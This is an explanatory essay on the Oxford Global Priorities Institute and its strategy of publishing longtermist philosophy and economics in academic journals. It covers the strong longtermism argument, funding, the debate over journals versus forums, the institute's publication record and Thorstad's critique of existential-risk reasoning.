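# Publishing longtermist research in academic journals: the strategy of Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill

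## What was the Global Priorities Institute, and how did it plan to enter academia?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the University of Oxford studied how to do the most good with limited resources. It opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its staff were mostly philosophers and economists, with some psychologists in later years. They called their subject global priorities research. Its hardest questions involve comparing very different causes, such as saving a child from malaria now and averting a pandemic centuries from now.

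GPI grew out of effective altruism, the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of the movement's founders were academics, but Michelle Hutchinson, who set GPI up, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that they had worked on effective altruism in their non-academic time (*Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world*, Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017). GPI planned to make effective altruism part of the ordinary work of philosophers and economists, mainly through papers in academic journals.

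### Longtermism and strong longtermism

Much of GPI's early research concerned longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, by Wiblin and Harris (2020), Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, compared a longtermist's particular concern for how the long-term future goes to an environmentalist's concern for the environment. Strong longtermism is the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today.

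Hilary Greaves, also an Oxford philosopher, was GPI's first director. In September 2019, she and MacAskill gave the stronger claim two exact versions in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Axiological strong longtermism holds that in a wide class of decisions, the best option, judged by what one can know beforehand, belongs to a fairly small set of options whose effects on the very long-run future are best. Deontic strong longtermism makes the same claim about the option one ought to choose. The "very long run" starts 100 or even 1,000 years from now, and earlier effects count for little more than tie-breakers.

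The argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. In the interview, MacAskill compares saving one life for certain with a 1 per cent chance of saving 110 lives from nuclear war. The gamble has an expected value of 0.01 × 110 = 1.1 lives, so a person who goes by expected value takes it, even though it fails 99 times in 100.

Greaves and MacAskill do the same multiplication for the whole human future. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years, with ten billion people in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would contain 10<sup>17</sup> people, and a 1 per cent chance of it gives an expected 10<sup>15</sup>. That is about 100,000 future people for every person alive today, and they think the figure is low because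 it leaves out space settlement.

They add the premise that a benefit counts the same whenever it comes. This matters a great deal because if well-being lost 1 per cent of its weight each year, everything after the first century would make up only 37 per cent of the total, even in an infinite future with a constant population. Without such a discount, the difference in expected value between two actions is *t*·Δ<sub>S</sub> + (*T* − *t*)·Δ<sub>L</sub>, where *t* is the length of the short run, *T* is the length of the whole future, and Δ<sub>S</sub> and Δ<sub>L</sub> are the average differences that one action makes, compared with the other, per unit of time in the short and the long run. On the figures above, the future has an expected length of 100,000 centuries, so a long-run effect outweighs a short-run one if its average size per century exceeds a hundred-thousandth of the effect in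 the first century.

All this assumes that someone today can shift the far future in a predictable direction. Greaves and MacAskill call this the most important gap in the simple argument and discuss it at length. The routes they consider include reducing the risk of human extinction, speeding up progress, steering civilisation towards a better state that could last, and funding research into further options. Their test case is an imaginary donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to spend it on whatever would improve the world most. They first assume total utilitarianism, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, and afterwards argue that the conclusion holds without it.

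Some readers will object to basing a decision on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) called this fanaticism and formed a working group on it in 2018. In an update that November, GPI conceded that arguments for reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, rely on expected value and sometimes even appear to support fanaticism.

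### Drafts, working papers, journals and forum posts

MacAskill expected sympathetic readers to find nothing striking in the paper, because he and Greaves had written it to answer people who depart from utilitarianism. Many of those people are academic philosophers, who debate in journals.

A journal paper begins as a draft that the author shows to colleagues and presents at seminars. The author or the author's institute may then release it as a working paper, a complete draft that anyone can read and cite before a journal accepts it, or even if none ever does. Next, the author submits it to a journal. If the editor thinks it worth considering, other specialists assess it in a process called peer review. The editor then rejects it, asks for changes or accepts it based on their reports. After a rejection, the author tries another journal.

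Academic publishing is slow. In *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, by Wiblin and Harris (2018), Greaves put the time from first idea to submission alone at about a year, even though philosophers run no experiments. One of her own papers took much longer to come out. In October 2018 she described a talk on the "parliamentary model", a proposal for people unsure which moral theory is right, in which the theories bargain over a decision like delegates. A working paper followed in 2019. The *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published the paper in 2023, according to the publication list that the Global Priorities Institute left on its website when it closed.

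Academics put up with the delay because their careers depend on it. Philosophers and economists largely agree on which journals in their field are best, and publishing in one counts heavily in hiring and promotion. According to Greaves, the strongest doctoral students in philosophy have typically published in one of the "best handful of journals", or come close, by the time they finish. Hutchinson thought that even a small blemish on their record could hurt a candidate for years, and that anyone who left academia would find it very difficult to get a top professorship later. She also said that philosophers think more highly of metaphysics than of ethics, and more highly of ethics than of applied ethics. Research on how to do good is applied almost by definition, so specialising in it was risky for a young philosopher.

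Authors can post articles on a community site such as the EA Forum without going through an editor or referees, and members of the effective altruism movement comment on them in public. The EA Forum's index of posts under the heading *Global Priorities Institute* lists two items dated 3 September 2019. MacAskill's post asking whether we live at the most influential time in history has 147 comments, while the link to *The Case for Strong Longtermism* has one. MacAskill later turned his post into a chapter of an academic book, which appeared in 2022.

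### Founding, name and staff

Hutchinson had a doctorate in applied ethics from Oxford and had run Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. A grant paid for her preparatory work. At the end of 2017 GPI was not yet a separate body. The Future of Humanity Institute, a neighbouring Oxford centre, officially employed Greaves, and Hutchinson had trouble recruiting for an institute that the university did not yet acknowledge. GPI became an institute of the university in January 2018. Besides Greaves and MacAskill, the first team included the philosopher Andreas Mogensen.

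People first called the project the "Institute for Effective Altruism". Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues that the university was happy with the change to "Global Priorities", but that the planners had their own reasons for it. "Effective altruism" can sound like advice to individuals, and the planners also wanted to study what governments and international bodies should do. They meant to work on the largest questions rather than matters such as whether to buy fair-trade coffee. Established academic terms like "welfare" came with meanings they might not want. A young movement may also need to rename itself in a few years, which an institute in a very old university cannot easily do.

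The new name also changed how the staff talked. Greaves said they did not use the term "effective altruism" in the research agenda or with academics. But they did not hide the connection. In its job description for a Senior Research Fellow in Economics, the institute told applicants to expect a 20-minute questionnaire about their interest in effective altruism and global priorities research.

Oxford requires an institute to belong to a faculty, and GPI belonged to Philosophy. This put off economists, who wanted to be in the Economics Department. Hutchinson worried that the institute would be seen as "philosophy plus", and so wanted it to concentrate on two disciplines before adding others. By October 2018 it had about four full-time researchers in philosophy and a smaller, part-time team in economics. Greaves attributed the imbalance partly to the institute having been founded by philosophers,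 and partly to the pressure to publish, which she thought was particularly cut-throat in economics.

Greaves directed the institute, and MacAskill had a limited role. Together they wrote its first research agenda, *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2017), for academics who might work at the institute or with it. In January 2020 MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that he gave GPI about a quarter of his time, for hiring, strategy and some academic research. Another quarter went to the Centre for Effective Altruism and to matters that came with being a well-known figure in the movement, and "the bulk" went to *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism for general readers. Greaves and Hutchinson give the fullest accounts of the institute's method.

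### How the group worked

A group of about four researchers would take a topic from the agenda and go through the existing literature. They looked for arguments that effective altruists found compelling or interesting but that were, in Greaves's words, "conspicuously absent from the academic literature". They drew up a list of possible papers from these arguments and ranked them by how far each would engage other academics and help effective altruists. Then they decided together who should write what, according to expertise, free time and enthusiasm. Colleagues might contribute a lot to a paper without being listed as authors. Greaves contrasted this with the "lone scholar" habits she knew from the philosophy of physics, where she said everybody was trying to look clever.

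The method worked best in the working group on risk, which asked whether cautious donors should prefer safe, short-term causes such as global health. In the resulting paper, Mogensen argues that the answer depends on what the donor is cautious about. Donors who want to be sure of making a difference personally should avoid extinction risk, because one person's contribution will almost certainly change nothing. But if they want above all to avoid very bad outcomes for the world, they have, if anything, more reason to work on it.

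Topics like these might not get into top journals, so Hutchinson planned for researchers to spend half their time on the shared agenda, which they had helped to write, and the other half on research of their own choosing. She expected many to use that second half for work that top journals would definitely take, even if it had nothing to do with GPI. The recruitment notice she posted for GPI in December 2017 offered philosophers four-year contracts without teaching duties and asked for "at least 50%" of their time on the agenda. The arrangement protected researchers' careers, but up to half of the research time GPI paid for could go to other subjects.

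GPI also tried to attract people earlier in their careers. About a dozen graduate students came each summer, roughly in May and June, to attend seminars and start projects under the supervision of GPI's staff. GPI offered doctoral students at Oxford prizes and the Parfit and Atkinson scholarships, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. Oxford might offer a philosophy student two years of funding when an American university offered five, so GPI's scholarships extended the Oxford funding. Wiblin asked whether the money might go to people who would have done this research anyway. Greaves replied that several promising students had raised the funding gap with GPI, but admitted that none of this could be measured precisely.

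### What it cost

In April 2018 the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* reported funding of over £2 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, over £1 million from the financier Luke Ding and £1 million from the investor Shamil Chandaria. Ding's money helped secure the posts of Greaves, MacAskill and Mogensen. Open Philanthropy's grant was for three early-career fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. A supplement in 2019 brought that grant to £2.41 million over five years.

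These sums buy less in a university than in a charity. A charity can hire someone before raising all the money for their salary, but Hutchinson explained that an institute at Oxford must first know where the money for the entire contract will come from. A permanent post needs an endowment whose interest can pay the salary indefinitely. She estimated this at about £5 million, which is more than all of GPI's seed funding. In some cases the university also charges indirect costs of between half the salary and nearly all of it. The senior fellowship in philosophy that GPI advertised in 2017 paid about £40,000 a year, so four years would cost about £160,000 in salary, or between £240,000 and £320,000 with indirect costs.

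Hutchinson had applied to the usual academic funders, with some success on small grants and little on large ones. Funding took about a year to arrive, and she often received no feedback on applications. She had more success with individual donors sympathetic to effective altruism, and GPI continued to rely on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave $3.3 million in 2020 for more early-career fellows and another £2.4 million in 2021. A grant of £2 million followed in August 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* (2022). With two later Open Philanthropy grants for operating costs, these awards total about $15 million.

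Hutchinson said in advance how donors could judge GPI's results. Her main measure was the number of articles on global priorities topics in top journals. She liked it because people tend to agree on what the top journals are, though it would take years to show anything. In the meantime she would count informal write-ups that could become papers, good academic visitors, and universities that taught courses on the subject. She also meant to track how many academics wrote papers in response to GPI's, since one paper with a new idea can start a line of research. If nobody was reading GPI's papers, she said, "we'll really have to try and rethink our strategy".

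## Why did they think journal papers were worth the wait, and what did critics answer?

In October 2018 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, put it to Greaves that effective altruists had already worked out many of the ideas GPI wanted to publish. He added that getting them into journals takes years and slows people down in having new ideas. Greaves agreed that this was a good concern to have. She said that some of GPI's papers would address questions to which nobody at the institute knew the answer. For papers that would write up ideas effective altruists already accepted, her main defence was teaching.

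### Students and governments

Greaves told Wiblin and Harris that lecturers design their courses around the academic literature, and that there was hardly any on these questions. Students therefore heard about effective altruism from websites, student societies and discussions in the pub. Only a small proportion heard of it at all, and many of those rejected it. She thought a more rigorous treatment would win over more students, including some who would later be world leaders.

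She offered no evidence that students said no for lack of rigour. MacAskill gathered some rough figures on a speaking tour for *What We Owe the Future*, using feedback forms he gave to everyone in the audience, and described them to Wiblin and Harris in January 2020. Among people who rated their prior knowledge at four or less, about half gave the talk six or seven out of seven for being convincing. The most common objection was that future people don't matter, or just "why should I care?" Moral philosophers seldom argue about this, because they take it for granted that when a person is born doesn't matter morally. MacAskill called the data noisy, and the audience had chosen to attend. Still, it seems that a good talk can persuade many newcomers, and that philosophers would not think their main objection worth a paper.

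Papers may do more to change what lecturers think. According to Greaves, many moral philosophers believed that effective altruism only made sense for utilitarians. She answered that it requires only the moral view that making the world better is worthwhile. She also thought philosophers spent too much time debating whether anyone is obliged to do the most good, and wanted them to discuss how to do it.

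Governments consult academics too, and Greaves thought they listened to economists more than to philosophers. GPI was weakest in economics, where she expected the most direct influence, and this was one reason it wanted more economists.

Wiblin suggested to Hutchinson that an academic paper may have no readers beyond its author and two referees, and she agreed that this was a risk. She told Wiblin and colleagues that, for research meant to guide donors, GPI had close links to the people who would use it. It shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism and had an Open Philanthropy staff member on its board, and neither link depended on a journal.

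### Questions without an answer

Greaves's own work shows how careful research can upset a view that effective altruists rely on. She used to think she could compare a malaria charity with one that reduces animal suffering by deciding how much a human life matters relative to a year of a cow's suffering. She told Wiblin and Harris that she had become much less confident in such comparisons after writing a paper on "cluelessness", the problem that an action's unforeseeable effects may matter more than its foreseeable ones. If the number of lives saved is only a proxy for a charity's total effect on the future, she would also need to know how much long-run value goes with each life saved.

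The parliamentary model, in which moral theories bargain over a decision, is another example. People had hoped it would avoid several problems with maximising expected moral value, but had mostly left it as a metaphor. Greaves made it precise with a standard tool from bargaining theory and found it did no better. For instance, a theory that is indifferent between two options has no reason to agree to the one the other theories prefer. She allowed that someone might find a better version.

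However, she had this result about five years before the journal published the paper. The example supports paying people to think carefully about such questions, but the journal added little to what her colleagues could learn from the work.

Greaves also said that donors should not fund GPI if they believe that effective altruists already have the big picture and that what remains is messy empirical work, such as finding out which technologies pose the biggest extinction threats. She directed those donors to the Future of Humanity Institute, which took its conclusions straight to governments and companies and did not try to publish in prestigious journals. She called this a division of labour and thought both institutes extremely valuable. By her account, then, the wait is worthwhile only for someone who thinks that the basic questions are still open, or that many more people need to hear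 the answers.

### Hutchinson's recruits and precedents

Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues in December 2017 that some very talented researchers would work for GPI only because it did not shut them out of other academic jobs later. Established academics might also move to more important topics, but they would need a proper academic post. A charity could offer neither group what it wanted. This is a good reason to be in a university but a weaker reason to publish global priorities research in journals, since a paper on any respected topic would protect a career, and GPI gave its researchers time to write those.

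Hutchinson also worried about what happens to movements that academics dislike. Her examples were cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules). Both attracted press attention early on, but neither grew much. She said there might be many reasons for this, including that researchers in cryobiology and chemistry tried to shut them out. Enthusiasts had been dismissive of these researchers and had received publicity before doing much of the science. She feared that effective altruism, with its quick answers and growing resources, could irritate people who had spent decades on similar problems.

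Her positive example was neoliberalism, which had a bad reputation in the 1940s and 1950s but had become the dominant school in economics by the 1970s, "at least partly through concerted effort". Its supporters had begun by developing their ideas in universities, where opponents could attack those ideas and future leaders would learn them.

None of these cases shows that academic support made the difference. Nobody has revived a frozen person, so cryobiologists may have rejected cryonics for the same reason the public did. Events helped the neoliberal economists, because inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, which was hard to explain with the prevailing economics. MacAskill also said in 2020 that advising the Chilean dictator Pinochet might have been an extremely bad strategic move for the neoliberals.

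Hutchinson's choice of cases is also a problem. In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, by Wiblin and Harris (2018), MacAskill complained about career advice that looks only at very successful people, and Wiblin compared it to judging a casino by talking to the winners at roulette. Hutchinson did include failures, but they were movements without academic support. She would also need movements that had such support and failed, and movements that did well without it. Effective altruism itself may be an example of the latter, since it grew before GPI had published anything. MacAskill said in the same interview that Giving What We Can had started as a side project of two philosophers, and that there were now about 100 local groups and thousands of people.

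Her cryonics example may still be a modest but useful warning. If the enthusiasts went wrong by dismissing the experts and seeking press coverage too soon, a movement can avoid that mistake by reading the experts' work and giving them credit.

### MacAskill's long horizon

MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris in 2020 that effective altruism is "not like a startup", which grows as fast as it can because arriving a few months early may decide who wins. He thought effective altruists were creating a culture that could be influential for a very long time. Influencing the world a hundred or two hundred years from now is very hard, he said, but sets of ideas have a good track record of doing so. His undergraduates still read Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" and John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*.

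He conceded that influencing academia does very little good over ten years, but his case rests on the next two centuries. A five-year wait matters less over that period, because it takes up only 2.5 per cent of two hundred years, compared with half of ten.

Wiblin asked why slow change should make ideas last. MacAskill replied that social systems have different built-in rates of change, with companies growing and dying quickly while academia is slow to change what it accepts. But although students still read Singer and Mill, most philosophy from the same years has disappeared from reading lists. MacAskill had made a similar point himself in 2018, when he put the median philosopher's contribution close to zero and the mean extremely high because of people like Aristotle and Mill. A single paper is therefore unlikely to have lasting influence. Mill was also not an academic. He worked for the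 East India Company and first published *Utilitarianism* in 1861 in *Fraser's Magazine*, which was written for general readers. *Utilitarianism* has lasted because lecturers kept teaching it, which supports Greaves's argument about syllabuses but gives little support to the case for publishing in journals.

Whether a journal paper is worth the wait depends heavily on the time horizon. Suppose a forum post reaches 200 committed readers at once and nobody after that, while a paper on the same subject reaches no one for five years and then 2,000 students a year, because lecturers have put it on their syllabuses. The post is ahead for the first five years, but after 30 years the paper has reached 50,000 students.

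A student who reads a paper for an exam will probably do less about it than a committed reader. If every reader of the post acts on it, the paper leads more people to act over 30 years only if more than one student in 250 acts on it. After the first row, the table uses an assumed rate of one in 100 and then adds further difficulties one at a time.

| Assumption | Post, after 5 or 30 years | Paper, after 5 years | Paper, after 30 years |
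|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every reader counts equally | 200 | 0 | 50,000 |
| One student in 100 acts | 200 | 0 | 500 |
| The same, with a 10 per cent chance each year that the subject stops mattering | 200 | 0 | about 99 |
| One student in 100 acts, but only one paper in 20 gets onto syllabuses | 200 | 0 | 25 |

The last two figures are expected values. In the third row, for example, the students of year six count for only 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53 per cent, of their number, and later ones for less. The paper comes out well ahead if it is taught widely and its subject stays important for decades, but behind if either is doubtful. The example also leaves out what the 200 early readers might do in the meantime, and how many of the students would have come across the idea anyway. An author can also do both, by putting a working paper online years before a journal prints it. The wait then matters much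 less, but the journal also adds less, to the extent that lecturers will assign a working paper.

### What journals leave out

MacAskill himself complained about publication delays in January 2018, the month GPI opened. His second major publication had taken five years from submission to print. He told Wiblin and Harris that he wanted people to build on his work and tell him where he was wrong, but with a lag like that, "I'm just not really going to learn very much".

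He also thought journals gave a distorted picture of what philosophers believe. A philosopher can't really publish an article that offers ten decent arguments for a view, even if together they are better evidence than one striking argument. New positions are easier to publish than good defences of old ones. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher in the effective altruism movement, wanted to write his doctorate on arguments for utilitarianism but was strongly discouraged because the subject seemed exhausted. Philosophers also prefer problems that let them show how clever they are, so practical ethics gets less attention than puzzles in decision theory.

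MacAskill had tried to publish applied work himself. His article on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more, appeared in a less prestigious venue than any of his other papers, and he had to "shoehorn" the ideas into a suitable form. He thought that Felicifia, an online forum with many undergraduate members, had done better than the academic literature on the practical implications of utilitarianism. He did not conclude that academics were worse thinkers. He expected to find the best work in universities on questions that suit academics, such as what morality is, because doctoral programmes and journals filter out so much that isn't worth reading. He advised looking elsewhere for answers to questions like which charity to give to.

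Wiblin asked Hutchinson about journals' preference for theoretical work. She replied that it wasn't a big problem for GPI, whose work would be mostly conceptual anyway. But earlier in the conversation she had described a case where it clearly was a problem. Philosophers have theories about how to act under moral uncertainty and about the value of creating people. She said that combining them is what "actually gives you your results of how you might act", but that philosophers often find this boring. Editors looking for theoretical novelty may well reject work that combines existing theories, even though donors need it.

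Effective altruists continued the argument on the EA Forum. In *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion*, Waschke-Wischedag (2023) warned people who publish only on websites that most researchers will never notice their work. A commenter replied that hardly anyone reads most academic papers, and that a careful forum post probably gets ten times as many readers. Another commenter objected that comments from the leading expert on a subject can be worth more than those of many people who only half understand it. Waschke-Wischedag was content with preprints, drafts that academic search engines can find and that need no referee. Preprints would address his concern about visibility without the wait, but not Greaves's concerns about prestige and teaching.

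### Persuading people and testing ideas

Publication can also signal an author's quality. *Is it better to blog or formally publish*, an online essay from Reducing Suffering, compares it to formal education: far fewer people have published academic articles than have blogs, so an article sets its author apart. But this signal helps the author whether or not the article's conclusion is true.

GPI wanted its papers both to persuade people and to test ideas, and these aims can conflict. Greaves hoped to win students over to what was, "according to us", the correct way of thinking. Hutchinson said some donors wanted ideas effective altruists already accepted, such as giving future well-being the same weight as present well-being, written up "extremely cleanly and well in order to be more persuasive". She also praised academia as a place where people attack an idea from all sides until its supporters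 know exactly why it is right. An institute that picks ideas it already believes, and hires people who are, as she put it, "relatively value-aligned from the start", may not look hard for reasons to drop them. Peer review only partly corrects for this, because referees judge whether an argument deserves publication and often recommend papers whose conclusions they reject.

GPI seems to have taken the testing seriously. Greaves said the parliamentary model had disappointed her, and Hutchinson named a question on which effective altruists might be wrong. Effective altruists usually count all the consequences of an action, whereas medical ethicists generally hold that a doctor should consider only the patient, not whether curing a social worker would help more people than curing a corporate tax lawyer. If the ethicists had good grounds, Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues, "maybe we should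 be thinking differently". Of the benefits of publishing in journals, such testing seems the hardest to get from a forum, where most readers already share the author's assumptions.

*Disciplined iconoclasm*, an EA Forum post from November 2025, makes a similar case by comparing expert opinion to the stock market. The market is often wrong, but few investors can beat it, because they must spot its errors without making worse ones. The post recommends academic publishing as a way to meet critics from outside the movement, under strict standards. A commenter who had published about ten AI-related papers replied that academia favours conventional topics and being "precisely wrong rather than approximately correct". The commenter gave both the EA Forum and academia an A minus. The post's author was not persuaded, and added that a journal open only to effective altruists would be an echo chamber.

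### Public, paid review

The Unjournal tries to keep expert review and do away with the journal. It calls conventional publishing "wasteful, slow, and rent-extracting". Its founder, Reinstein (2023), said in a presentation that review in economics takes between six months and ten years. At the end, readers learn only which journal accepted the paper.

The Unjournal's staff choose a paper that is already online, or accept one from its author, and pay specialists to assess it. The specialists write reports and give numerical ratings, the author can reply, and The Unjournal publishes everything online. The author can still send the paper to a journal at any time. By November 2023 the project had published 21 evaluations of ten papers, with five replies from authors.

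One of these exchanges shows what public review can add. A cost-effectiveness analysis assumed that $86 million would be enough to prevent about 40 per cent of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. An evaluator called this "prima facie absurd" and said such problems could reverse the paper's conclusions. The authors agreed that the figure was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

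Donors often can't wait for a journal. Reinstein cites a water treatment grant of up to $64.7 million, which Open Philanthropy funded in 2022 on the recommendation of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The announcement cited two working papers, neither of which had apparently been peer reviewed. One found that treating water cuts young children's odds of dying by about a quarter. A public evaluation within months could have informed a decision of that size, but a journal's decision several years later would have come too late.

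This would have been little help to most of GPI's researchers, because the Unjournal does not cover philosophy or pure theory. Reinstein also listed getting its evaluations to "count" in academia as an unsolved problem. A young economist with an excellent public rating would still need to publish in journals to get a permanent job.

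## What did the strategy produce between 2018 and 2025?

Hutchinson had proposed to judge the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) mainly by its articles in top journals. GPI's closing list of publications identifies which authors were staff and which were research affiliates, who held posts elsewhere. It also includes papers by outside authors who had contributed to GPI's working paper series. GPI's staff did well in the top philosophy journals but had no papers in the top economics journals.

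### Papers in top journals

The table covers six leading philosophy journals and the five journals that economists usually rank highest. A paper counts as a staff paper if any author has a star, as an affiliate paper if no author has a star but at least one has a hash, and as an outside paper otherwise. One of the staff papers was still forthcoming when GPI closed.

| Journal | Staff | Affiliates | Outside authors |
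|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Noûs* | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| *Ethics* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *The Journal of Philosophy* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *Philosophy & Public Affairs* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Mind* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Philosophy total** | **14** | **0** | **4** |
| *American Economic Review* | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *Econometrica* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Journal of Political Economy* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
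| *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Review of Economic Studies* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Economics total** | **0** | **3** | **1** |

Counting only six journals is a strict standard for philosophy. Adding *Philosophical Studies*, *The Philosophical Quarterly*, the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophers' Imprint*, which philosophers also respect, brings the staff total to 30.

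Hutchinson was right that the measure would take years to show anything. None of the 14 papers is dated before 2020, and eight were either published in 2024 or later or still forthcoming. Six staff members wrote them, some with co-authors. Mogensen wrote four, and MacAskill, Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas, David Thorstad and Hayden Wilkinson wrote two each. Greaves wrote none of the 14, but published papers in edited books and in other journals, such as *The Monist*.

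Open Philanthropy's awards of about $15 million come to a little over $1 million for each of the 14 papers. This overstates the cost of each paper, because the money also paid for the economists, the visitors and all the other papers.

Some of these papers would probably have appeared without GPI. MacAskill had written his doctorate on moral uncertainty, the subject of his 2020 paper in *Noûs* with the philosopher Toby Ord. "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", by Beckstead and Thomas, is a less clear case. In *Ethics and the Future*, a reading list for a 2021 Yale seminar, Kagan told students that the paper repeats the main arguments of a chapter of Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. But Beckstead had left academia for grantmaking, and without Thomas the arguments might never have reached a journal. GPI generally hired people who were likely to publish well anywhere, so it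 probably changed what they wrote about more than how much they published.

GPI seems to have made less difference to the economics papers. Antony Millner's paper on how to discount the future came out in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Economics journals are slow, so he had probably done most of the research before GPI opened. Charles Jones of Stanford published a paper in the same journal in 2022 on economic growth with a falling population, but he had studied how growth depends on population since the 1990s. GPI may have had more influence on his 2024 paper about artificial intelligence, which weighs growth against existential risk, but that paper appeared in a separate journal, *American Economic Review: Insights*.

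GPI's own economists published in good specialist journals such as the *Journal of Development Economics*. A star beside one of these papers does not always mean that someone wrote it at GPI. For example, a 2020 paper by Eva Vivalt has a star, but it came out two years before she succeeded Greaves as director.

### The paper that no journal published

GPI's best-known paper is missing from the table because it was never published in a journal. Greaves and MacAskill had a manuscript called "The case for longtermism" by April 2019, when *topics in global priorities research* (MacAskill and Tarsney 2019) listed it as the core reading for the first week of an Oxford graduate seminar. It became a working paper that September under the title *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and a revised version followed in 2021. It appeared in print in September 2025, two months after GPI closed, as a chapter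 of *Essays on Longtermism*. Greaves was one of three editors of the book, a peer-reviewed, open-access volume of 30 chapters from Oxford University Press.

Lecturers were assigning the paper before then. In March 2021, Jeff Sanford Russell assigned the opening sections in *The End of the World*, a course at the University of Southern California. Jake Nebel's *longtermism syllabus* lists the paper as the first main reading for his graduate seminar, and the *Longtermism syllabus MCMP* (2022), for a course in Munich, lists it as recommended reading.

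Kagan, a well-known moral philosopher, assigned or recommended 11 works from GPI's list. Seven of them had not yet appeared in a journal, and three still hadn't when GPI closed. He also assigned chapters of Beckstead's dissertation, an article from the 80,000 Hours website and much of Ord's *The Precipice*, a book for general readers.

University courses are the best evidence that research changed what students learn, as Greaves hoped it would. Stafforini's *Courses on longtermism* lists 14 courses on longtermism and related topics, most of them at universities, including Chicago, Harvard, Stanford and MIT. Some deal with biotechnology or the history of catastrophes and don't owe much to GPI. But Kagan said that the reading list from MacAskill and Tarsney's eight-week course had helped him tremendously. In 2022, GPI expanded that course into a 12-week syllabus and published it as *Global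 Priorities Research*.

The same evidence weakens the case for journals. Greaves had said that lecturers design courses around the academic literature, but these lecturers were willing to teach a good working paper by Oxford philosophers, or even a web page. Money and personal contact also helped to get courses taught. Open Philanthropy gave lecturers grants to develop such courses, including one for a Princeton seminar in 2023. Kagan chose his topic because Joshua Monrad, who drafted a possible syllabus for him, insisted that it would make a good seminar.

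MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* reached far more people. Basic Books, a trade publisher, released it in August 2022, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller within weeks. The lecturer for *PHI 3911 Longtermism*, an advanced undergraduate seminar, assigned it as a popular reading. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists the book and the strong longtermism paper as canonical defences of longtermism. Neither had appeared in a journal when the book came out.

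Journals may still have helped indirectly. Greaves and MacAskill had the kind of academic records that lead strangers to take a draft seriously, and they had built those records partly by publishing in journals. The same working paper by an unknown author would probably have had fewer readers.

Debate in journals was slow, however. In 2019, MacAskill wrote a forum post on whether we live at the most influential time. Mogensen's response to its argument came out in the journal *Analysis* in 2024, although both men had worked at GPI throughout.

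### A critic on the staff

Some of the strongest objections to longtermism came from GPI itself. Many longtermists believe both that the risk of human extinction is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023, David Thorstad, then a researcher at GPI, argued that the first belief tends to undermine the second. He granted his opponents total utilitarianism and expected value so that they could not dismiss the argument by rejecting its ethics.

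He began with a simple model of Ord's, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* but cannot change later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The benefit is therefore *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*, which does not depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, and removing it altogether is worth one century, whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A higher risk leaves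 more to remove, but it also means that survivors can expect a shorter future.

Thorstad then relaxed the assumptions. Even if the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from today, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century. He thought the best way to avoid this result was to adopt the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. But he argued that the evidence for it is weak.

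The value of reducing risk this century depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. Greaves and MacAskill use a 1 per cent chance that humanity lasts ten million centuries. If the risk were the same in every century, it would have to be about one in two million to give that chance, whereas Ord puts this century's risk at one in six. But suppose the 1 per cent chance applies only if humanity survives this century. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 centuries. With a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, the same reduction is worth a twentieth of a century.

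Longtermists made much the same reply on the EA Forum. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that Thorstad's argument requires there to be almost no chance of getting the risk down to near zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give survival for a billion years either a very high or a very low probability. This seems a good reply to the simple model, since hardly anyone can be certain that the risk will stay constant. However, it makes the value of preventing extinction depend on a guess about risks thousands of centuries away, which nobody knows how to check.

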